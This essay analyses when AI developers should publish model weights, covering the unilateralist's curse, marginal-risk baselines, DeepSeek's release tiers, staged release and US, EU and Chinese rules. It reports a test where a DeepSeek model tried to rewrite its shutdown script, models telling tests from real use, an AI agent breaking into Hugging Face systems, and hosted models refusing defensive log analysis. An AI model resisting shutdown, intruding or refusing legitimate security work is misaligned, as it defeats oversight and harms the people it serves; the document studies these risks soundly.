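Developers also have to estimate the danger, and their estimates will differ. If any one of them can publish, the most optimistic estimate decides the matter for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N developers wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is

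1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is true even if every developer wants what is best for society and none is reckless.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

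The curse also affects reversible decisions, but Bostrom and colleagues consider it milder there. If one of ten developers wrongly offers a dangerous model as a hosted service, it can shut the service down when it learns of the mistake. If it publishes the weights, the other nine developers' caution no longer prevents anyone from getting that model.

The figure of 65% depends on the developers' errors being independent, which they probably are not. Developers run many of the same tests and read the same research, so if one overlooks a danger, the others may miss it too. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%. The real figure should lie between the two.

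A developer can correct for the curse by treating other developers' restraint as evidence. Suppose 10% of models like its own are dangerous and every developer judges correctly 90% of the time. If the developer judges its model safe, it can lower its estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 1%. If one other developer disagrees, the estimate goes back to 10%, and if two disagree, it rises to 50%. But this works only if the others are holding back because of the danger. Many companies keep their weights private to protect their revenue, so their restraint is weak evidence about whether publishing would be safe.

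Group decisions are another remedy. If the ten developers voted and all respected the majority's decision, a dangerous model would win approval about once in 7,000 times, again assuming independent errors. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and they kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite problem, because a single mistaken veto could block a safe release. National laws, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, can recreate the curse between countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a release will allow it.

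Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule against acting alone, given how much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that deference to authority may once have been so strong that the curse usefully offset it. For open weights, the historical average matters less than the size of the worst outcome. A developer who publishes a harmless model against everyone's advice does some good, but that case is little guide to releasing a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

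### What a developer can learn without publishing

The example assumed that one period of waiting reveals the truth. But some harms may appear only once many people use a technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that regulators' ability to learn from real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. By contrast, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt such technologies gradually when it can learn about their risks over time. The disagreement depends largely on whether that learning requires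 widespread use.

Gans adds that his case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible. His argument therefore supports offering a hosted model widely more than it supports publishing weights, since a hosted model also reaches millions of real users and its developer can still withdraw it. In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

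Hosting cannot reveal everything, though. Criminals who know a company reads its logs may stay away until they can run the model privately. People may also improve a published model in ways nobody tried beforehand, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that such improvements can raise the model's abilities well beyond what the original safety tests showed. Even OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss could cover only the methods and tools available at the time.

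Releasing a model's weights is also an unreliable way to learn about these risks, because misuse of downloaded copies may stay hidden until it causes visible damage. By then, the information can improve decisions about the next model, but it is too late to change the decision to release this one.

The value of waiting therefore depends on how good the available tests are. Suppose that the developer in the example has a test that never raises a false alarm but catches only a share s of dangerous models. Waiting, then publishing if the model passes, is worth

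9 − 14 × (1 − s),

where 14 is the 10% chance of danger multiplied by the net loss of 140 from publishing a dangerous model in the second period. This exceeds 5 only if s is above about 71%. Developers cannot be confident that their tests are that good. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good results harder to trust.

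Information is also worthless if it cannot change the decision. Before the British and American institutes had published their assessment, Moonshot AI promised to release Kimi K3's weights by a fixed date. Announcing a date makes it harder for a developer to act on bad news. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, that company had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Such a sequence has quasi-option value if some possible result would have led the developer to withhold the weights.

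### Who loses while the developer waits

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where delaying emissions cuts postpones unrecoverable spending but causes irreversible warming. Keeping a model closed might, for instance, delay a treatment until it is too late for some patients, or entrench the power of a few companies. In the example, any extra loss above 4 from waiting reverses the decision.

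Withholding model weights can hurt defenders, as a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts how an autonomous agent got into parts of the company's production systems. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause. Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. This is a single incident, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work or how long it takes to get an exception.

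Commey's broader argument is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A government or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital's security staff cannot. He assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). With his illustrative rates, the results after one year are:

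| Group | Rate of finding a substitute (per year) | Chance of still lacking one after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Casual misusers | Close to 0 | Close to 100% |

On these figures, withholding a model for a year holds back casual misusers most, but it also holds back defenders more than it does the most capable attackers. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much harm the casual misusers would do and how well defenders would use the model. The rates are assumptions, and Commey shows that the ranking of attackers and defenders reverses if defenders find substitutes faster.

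A developer can also give selected defenders the model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a race. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a patch, while attackers need only a working exploit. If both sides get the model at once, attackers still have fewer steps to complete. In the paper's calculations, giving defenders a head start works better than either releasing the model immediately or withholding it from everyone, though the paper takes its estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models.

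How long the head start should last depends on how fast defenders work. In Commey's model, defenders put a protection in place at a rate μ per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate λ. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers find a substitute and before public release at time τ is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With his baseline rates for defenders (μ = 2.5) and attackers (λ = 0.95), a six-month head start succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year head start 70%, and no delay raises the success rate above 72%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers quick (λ = 4), even a year succeeds only 11% of the time. A longer delay adds little in that case, and the developer would do more good by helping defenders work faster. Project Glasswing's experience with volunteer maintainers suggests the same.

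### Deciding with guessed probabilities

All these calculations need a probability of disaster, and nobody has a record of past disasters from which to estimate one. Small differences in the guess can change the decision. In the original example, with no rival and a perfect test, publishing now is better if the chance of danger is below about 7%, and waiting is better above that. Two experts might reasonably estimate 5% and 10%, and so reach opposite decisions.

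Commey's results are similarly sensitive to assumptions. He compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% when he narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32% when he widened them. He warns that these shares are not probabilities. He also lists six quantities that a real decision would need but nobody has measured, including how long attackers take to find substitutes and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

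Expected values can also mislead when the possible loss is very large. At a 5% chance of danger, each release in the example looks worthwhile, but ten independent releases would carry a 40% chance of at least one disaster. Society might accept that risk if it could absorb the loss, but not necessarily if the loss were an epidemic.

Much of this uncertainty matters less if the developer hosts the model while it waits. Suppose that hosting gives society 6 of the 10 units in the first period, and that the developer can switch the model off before it does serious harm. The options then compare as follows:

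| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Withhold, then decide | Host, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 20% | −10 | 8 | 14 |

Hosting first is now the best choice whenever the chance of danger is above about 3%, so the two experts who disagreed over whether the chance was 5% or 10% would give the same advice. This still assumes that the developer learns whether the model is dangerous and that no rival publishes first. Hosting may also be worth less than 6 to people who cannot send their data to an outside company.

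The irreversibility effect therefore supports a limited delay better than a permanent refusal to publish. To justify the delay, a developer should be able to name the question it is trying to answer, the date it expects an answer by, and the result that would make it keep the weights private. If an equivalent model becomes public before then, most of the reason for waiting disappears.

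## Judging a release against models already public

Withholding a model prevents little if people can already download one that is as good. Developers therefore often justify a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. This is a reasonable way to assess a single release, but each release permanently adds to the models that later ones are compared against, which makes the next release look less risky.

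### Estimating marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The example in the table concerns criminals who might use a newly published model to break into small companies' networks.

| Step | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what with the model? | Criminals with a few thousand dollars attack small companies |
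| Existing risk | How much of this harm is possible without the model? | They already have security-testing software and resold access to hosted models |
| Existing defences | What already prevents or limits it? | Patches, a second proof of identity at login, prosecution |
| Added risk | How much more harm does the model make possible, given those defences? | The increase in successful break-ins |
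| Ease of defence | How easily can people protect themselves against the increase? | Companies could patch faster, but many would not |
| Assumptions | What does the estimate take for granted? | That criminals can run the model, and that test networks resemble real ones |

How much risk a release adds depends on what counts as existing risk. Suppose that criminals without any open-weight model would break into 10 of every 1,000 small companies in a year, that Kimi K3 raises this to 20, and that a new open-weight model would raise it to 22. The new model adds 2 break-ins, or 10%, to the total with K3, but that brings the total to 12, or 120%, more than it would be without any open-weight models.

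Kapoor and colleagues studied open models as a class, so they compared them with existing technologies such as web search and closed models. A developer deciding on a single release usually compares it with the best models already public, including open-weight ones. K3's ten extra break-ins then count as existing risk, and the new developer is responsible for only two. Once published, an open-weight model stays in this comparison, whereas a hosted model can drop out, as Claude Fable 5 did for 19 days in June 2026.

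Hosted models are hard to include in the baseline. Their safeguards block some requests, so a criminal may get less help from a leading hosted model than from a weaker open one. A developer that counts the hosted model's full ability as existing risk will underestimate what its own release adds. Zhang warns that marginal risk can mislead because people must first agree on a baseline, which they often find difficult. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues still find that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

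The benefits of a release should also be judged against models already public. If a model adds little risk because similar ones are public, it probably also adds little benefit for the researchers and small firms who already use them. A developer that weighs the full benefits of openness against only the marginal risk will nearly always decide to publish.

### OpenAI's comparison and what followed

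When OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss in 2025, it used both a fixed limit and a comparison with existing open-weight models. A modified version of the model had to stay below the company's "High" threshold regardless of what else was public. OpenAI also considered the modified model's small margin over existing open-weight models in biology. Zhang notes that the study allowed for the release adding new biological capabilities, and OpenAI accepted that addition.

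gpt-oss then joined the models against which later developers measure their own. Reflection AI, for example, included gpt-oss-120b among the models it compared with Beam, whose biological risk it rated as "Limited". Each company's comparison may have been fair. But Beam could deserve that relative rating even if all the models in the comparison were dangerous.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek turned this kind of comparison into a formal rule on December 3, 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company calls L1, L2 and L3:

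| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and the committee's approval |

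A red line is an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a general framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The red lines depend on where people use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it enables them to do. For L2 models, DeepSeek must also consider releasing in stages and give priority to safeguards that still work after publication, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi.

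DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model can trail the leaders on average and still lead in one dangerous area. A developer cannot release a model's safe abilities and withhold the rest, so reaching tier L3 in any one area triggers the strictest conditions for the whole model.

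DeepSeek also approves hosting and publication separately, and tests every candidate for publication without the filters that protect its hosted service. In one test, part of an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of runs without the filters, but in only 12% with them. Testing only the hosted version would have missed most of this behaviour.

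Switching off the filters is still a milder test than OpenAI's, because OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas. Tse and colleagues recommend the harsher test because they think developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it after further training.

gpt-oss shows how hard it can be to assign a tier. In biology, the modified model was about level with the closed o3 on some tests and clearly behind it on others, so it could have been L2 or L3 depending on which tests the reviewers trusted. DeepSeek leaves such cases to expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. If the reviewers find the remaining risk unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing an ability could also move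 a model down a tier, which gives developers a reason to filter their training data as Moonshot AI did for K3.1 Pro.

### Adding society's defences

In November 2026, a few weeks before DeepSeek's announcement, Concordia AI and Z.AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It also uses marginal risk but adds societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the conditions of use, the people who might misuse the model and the abilities it gives them together outpace what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

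- Green: the developer can publish the weights with standard precautions, because even modified versions would pose an acceptable risk.
- Yellow: the developer restricts or stages access, for example by hosting the model while it evaluates a full release.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

They also argue that a danger threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer of an open-weight model can no longer control who uses it or how.

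In a comparison between models, K3's availability is a reason to allow a slightly stronger model. But software maintainers and hospitals have limited resilience, and attackers using K3 may already have used up some of their capacity to deal with attacks. If so, K3's availability is a reason for more caution, unless defenders have used K3 to add more capacity than attackers have used up.

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions. They also base the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter evaluation for those well below. As closed models improve, increasingly capable open models will qualify for lighter evaluation. As a partial remedy, they recommend that developers periodically review whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

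### How small increases add up

Suppose that developers publish ten models in turn, each raising the risk by 10% over the strongest model already public. After the tenth, the risk is

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times its starting level. A reviewer who looked only at the latest increase would have seen 10% every time.

Tests may not detect increases of this size. If the first public model scores 20% on a 100-question test and each new model scores a tenth higher than the last, the scores rise by only two to five points at a time. Two equally good models could easily differ by six or seven points through luck, so a reviewer could honestly report no clear difference ten times in a row while the score rose from 20% to 52%.

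A small rise in a benchmark score can also bring a large rise in risk. A model that completes each step of a 32-step attack with probability 0.90, independently of the other steps, completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. With a probability of 0.95 per step, it succeeds 19% of the time, more than five times as often. Developers therefore need to estimate marginal risk in terms of harm, which is much harder than comparing benchmark scores.

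Real increases have often been larger than 10%. K3's score on ExploitBench, for example, was a third higher than GLM-5.2's.

There is still a good argument for marginal reasoning. If the developer of the tenth model decided not to release it, the risk would stay at 2.36 times its starting level, because the first nine models would still be public. The direct effect of releasing the tenth model is therefore a 10% increase in risk.

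Judging a release only against models already public leaves out its effect on later decisions. If developers allow themselves to release anything up to 10% above the strongest public model, each release that exceeds that model raises the limit for the next developer. The tenth developer is therefore partly responsible for the eleventh model as well as its own, especially if others can build on the tenth model's weights.

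### Limits that do not move

One remedy is a fixed red line, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold, which depends on what a model can do and not on what else is available. Another is to freeze the baseline, so that developers keep comparing new models with those that were public on a chosen date. Cumulative accounting adds up the increases from successive releases and limits the total. With invented limits, these rules would stop the sequence of ten releases at different points:

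| Rule | First release it blocks |
|---|---|
| At most 25% above the strongest public model | None |
| At most 25% above the models public at the start | The third, which is 33% above |
| At most 50% in total from all releases | The fifth, which brings the total to 61% |
| Never more than twice the starting risk | The eighth, which reaches 2.14 times |

Mathematically, the last three rules are all ceilings, but they differ in what a developer must know to apply them and in how they fail.

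A fixed red line requires an estimate of absolute danger, which is harder to make than a comparison with models already public. A developer will also be tempted to redraw the line if a rival has already published a model that can help novices make a known pathogen, because withholding an equivalent model would mean giving up users and revenue while protecting few people.

Freezing the baseline makes measurement easier because testers can run the old models and the new one on the same tasks. But the comparison becomes less useful as the baseline ages. A baseline frozen in August 2025, when gpt-oss came out, would now weigh against releasing many models weaker than K3. Withholding those models would deprive users of them without keeping much from criminals.

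Cumulative accounting addresses the total directly, but somebody has to track it across all developers. If ten companies each add 10%, none is responsible for most of the rise, and the one that reaches the limit bears the consequences of the others' releases. A shared limit could also encourage developers to publish early, before rivals use up the allowance.

A limit on added risk that resets every year only slows the rise. If the limit were 50%, developers could release four models a year that each raised the risk by 10%, and after five years the risk would be about 6.7 times its starting level (1.1^20). That could still be acceptable if defences improved at least as quickly, so a yearly limit makes sense only if someone also measures the defences, as Tse and colleagues propose.

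### Testing DeepSeek's top tier

DeepSeek's policy would handle the sequence of ten releases better than a simple comparison would. Each model is stronger than anything already public, so it would fall into L2 or L3 and need a red-line analysis. If the red line were set at twice the starting risk, an accurate analysis would stop the eighth model. This protection comes from the red lines, which do not depend on other models. The tiers only determine whether DeepSeek has to check the red lines and how large a safety margin it must show.

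The tiers themselves move. Suppose that DeepSeek has a model with a risk level of 2.4 and that the red line is at 2. The model stays the same while others improve:

| | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.8 | 2.3 | L3 |
| Some months later | 1.9 | 2.8 | L2 |
| After a rival publishes | 2.6 | 3.4 | L1 |

The model is over the red line at all three levels. DeepSeek has to run the analysis that should reveal this in L3 and L2, but not in L1, because a rival has already published a more dangerous model. A model is therefore exempt from the moving baseline only while it remains in the top tier. If recent lags of two to ten months continue, it will not remain there long.

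K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot AI's own exploit test, but DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved slightly more than K3.1 Pro. Despite its large improvement over K3, K3.1 Pro would belong in L1, the lowest tier, if it were judged against V4.1-Flash on that test alone.

DeepSeek has two other rules that might catch a dangerous L1 model. It says it will not release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, and its reviewers must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. 程 does not report any cumulative total that would block a release, so the record may not affect the decision. A simpler fix would be to run the red-line analysis on every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its tier, which would add no work for small models that are clearly harmless.

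Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek applied its top tier strictly, because the company keeps its record of the safety margin internal and has not committed to publishing the full analysis. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek does separate the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 刘 doubts whether such voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

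It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. By December 4, the day after its publication, the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that users had saved. DeepSeek may simply be correcting it. In the policy, DeepSeek promises that the documentation for each new model will summarise the test results and give the reasons for releasing it. If DeepSeek keeps that promise, it could name the reference models it used and add a comparison with those of a year earlier, so that readers can check for a moving baseline.

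## Rules that apply before weights are published

A regulator can order a company to switch off a dangerous hosted model, but withdrawing published weights does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. A rule meant to keep a dangerous capability from the public therefore has to apply before the weights are published, based on tests and forecasts. The European Union and China have rules that can apply at that stage, and US politicians have proposed several, but none of them lets a government reliably stop a developer in another country.

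### Staged release and the eleven days of Kimi K3

Staged release delays the irreversible step of publishing the weights. A developer first offers the model to selected testers or as a hosted service, widens access if nobody finds a serious danger, and publishes the weights last. Until then, the developer can still return to an earlier stage. Staged release gives the developer control only if the tests finish before publication and someone with the power to stop publication is willing to act on the results.

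Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026. The British and American institutes published their assessment on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights on July 27. Outsiders therefore had a week to test the model and four days to act on the results.

A week was enough for a preliminary test of K3's hacking ability. But even the full eleven days would have been too short to study whether the model helps novices in a laboratory, since the 2025 trial took about three months.

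Moonshot AI could have cancelled the upload, though it had already promised a date. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that the Chinese government could also have stopped it, and infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Cheung and Wang quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights.

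The two governments that had tested K3 had no such power. The US government might have pressed Hugging Face, which is based in New York, not to host the files, but Moonshot AI could have used a Chinese repository or a torrent instead.

### The NTIA report: monitor first

President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, to review the risks and benefits of open weights. In 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict those then available. NTIA wrote in the *Recommendations* chapter of its report that there was too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Restrictions would also have hindered the research needed to settle the question.

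Restrictions work best before a capability first appears in an open-weight model, because removing it afterwards may be impossible. But the *Background* chapter of NTIA's report acknowledges that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

NTIA's solution was to watch closed models, which usually reach a capability first. It called the capability lag (the time before open models catch up) the "policymaking runway". For each risk, officials would choose an indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses in advance. The responses could include allowing a class of models only as hosted services, or making distribution platforms keep certain weights off their sites.

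This plan requires the government to act before open developers catch up. AISI estimates that they lag by four to seven months in hacking, which leaves little time to gather evidence, agree on a response and put it into law. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Monitoring had improved by July 2026, since an American institute helped measure K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. But the government could not legally have stopped the release, whatever the tests found.

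### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics of the early drafts objected that nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers, so the requirement would in effect have banned open weights. Wiener narrowed it so that, in the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them.

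The change made the duty possible to meet, but publishing a model now reduced what its developer had to be able to shut down. If the bill had applied to K3, Moonshot AI would have had to be able to switch the model off for everyone on July 26, but only for its own customers on July 28.

A separate clause, which did more to restrain publication, prohibited developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to take reasonable care over the risks of modified versions, which they could do for an open-weight model only before publishing it.

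Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans but has no shutdown duty. Congress may prevent California from trying again. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would freeze state AI laws for three years.

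### Tests and bans in the 2026 US debate

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. On August 4 the White House showed AI companies its framework for these reviews. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, says that participation is voluntary and that the tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government might review one later if its abilities jumped. Hess (2026) adds in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

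If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, this exemption covers the wrong models. The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 had just shown that the government could get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, but it cannot recall published weights. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement about capability, because American open-weight models trailed the closed ones by months. But a later review of a model whose abilities have jumped is useful only if someone notices the jump before the weights are public.

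K3 also revived proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists several that stop short of a ban, including limits on government purchases and official security warnings. It also reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. The government had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation.

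None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from uploading a model. They would mainly affect Americans who obey the law, which Dario Amodei gives as a reason for opposing a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* quotes him saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would instead require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

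Congress could require an American developer to pass such a test before publishing weights. It could not require this of Moonshot AI, but the company might agree to a test in return for access to American customers.

### The European Union: duties without a working recall

The EU's AI Act spares open-source developers some documentation duties, but not if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the line with more than

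10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

of training data, and several recent open-weight models have used more than that.

Providers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The last two duties are hard to carry out on copies the provider cannot see or change. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, takes this difficulty into account. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model. One of the code's example safeguards is staged access, in which the developer does not offer the weights for download at first.

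The code also calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to retrain the model, as appropriate for how the provider plans to distribute it. Read strictly, this could rule out publishing a dangerous model whose only protection is its training to refuse, since others can cheaply undo that training. But the provider itself judges whether its safeguards are adequate, and it does not need the European Commission's approval to publish.

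After a model is released, the Commission can use its powers under the Act to ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these powers, six days after K3's weights came out. A recall would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The fine may matter more, because a developer considers that risk before publishing.

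### China: registration and a draft export list

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so China has more power over the leading releases than any other country. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of rules. As Cheung and Wang describe it, developers would only have to file basic technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and fall under export controls, and technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons.

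From June, officials held private talks about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the Commerce Ministry led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, and invited comments until November 15. Until the final list applies, a temporary rule, which took effect immediately, requires companies to register before transferring any of these technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so the controls would not apply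 once a technology has been published in these ways.

In an interview published by 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that foreigners could use a restricted model through an API or an app without this counting as an export, but that installing the model on servers abroad would count as one.

The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite position in June, when it restricted access to Anthropic's hosted models but did not restrict published weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's claim that access is an export as novel. The Chinese distinction fits the problem of irreversibility better, since only handing over weights is permanent.

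The draft would leave most open releases almost unrestricted. Developers who want to publish restricted technology as open source would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they filed. The state would have a record of the release but would not normally review it.

The spokesperson's examples of prohibited technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is only restricted. Under the temporary rule, companies have to decide for themselves whether a general-purpose model that can do these things counts as one of the listed technologies.

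The first results were permissive. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22. Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, two days after China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described the new list as still a proposal. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now.

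### Why Beijing has allowed releases so far

Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks officials have so far judged the benefits to be greater than the risks. Open models have brought Chinese companies users, investors and talent, and they put pressure on American rivals' prices. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because identity checks and surveillance would let them trace any attempt to reach many people in China.

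In his view, cyberattacks worry officials more, but China was already vulnerable to foreign governments, and other attackers need skill and computing power as well as a model. He thinks a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen might change their minds. Even then, they could require safeguards such as filtered training data instead of banning publication.

Webster also sees an advantage for China in being behind. If the leading Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, American companies should run into any new danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release, or learn from the American response and allow the release with extra safeguards. NTIA's plan also relied on closed models for early warning.

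That warning is less reliable than it seems, because the American models run behind safeguards that an open-weight version would lack. Six months without a disaster might show only that those safeguards worked, not that a government could safely allow a release without them. The warning period can also be much shorter than six months, as it was with K3.1 Pro.

Companies may also stop publishing weights for their own reasons. Alibaba offered its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through an API, a decision Webster attributes mainly to the company's cloud business. But Alibaba resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8.

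### When the developer is abroad

The rules differ most in what they can do about a foreign developer:

| Rule | Status | Effect before a domestic release | Effect on a model published abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House tests | Voluntary | Covers only the most capable closed models | None |
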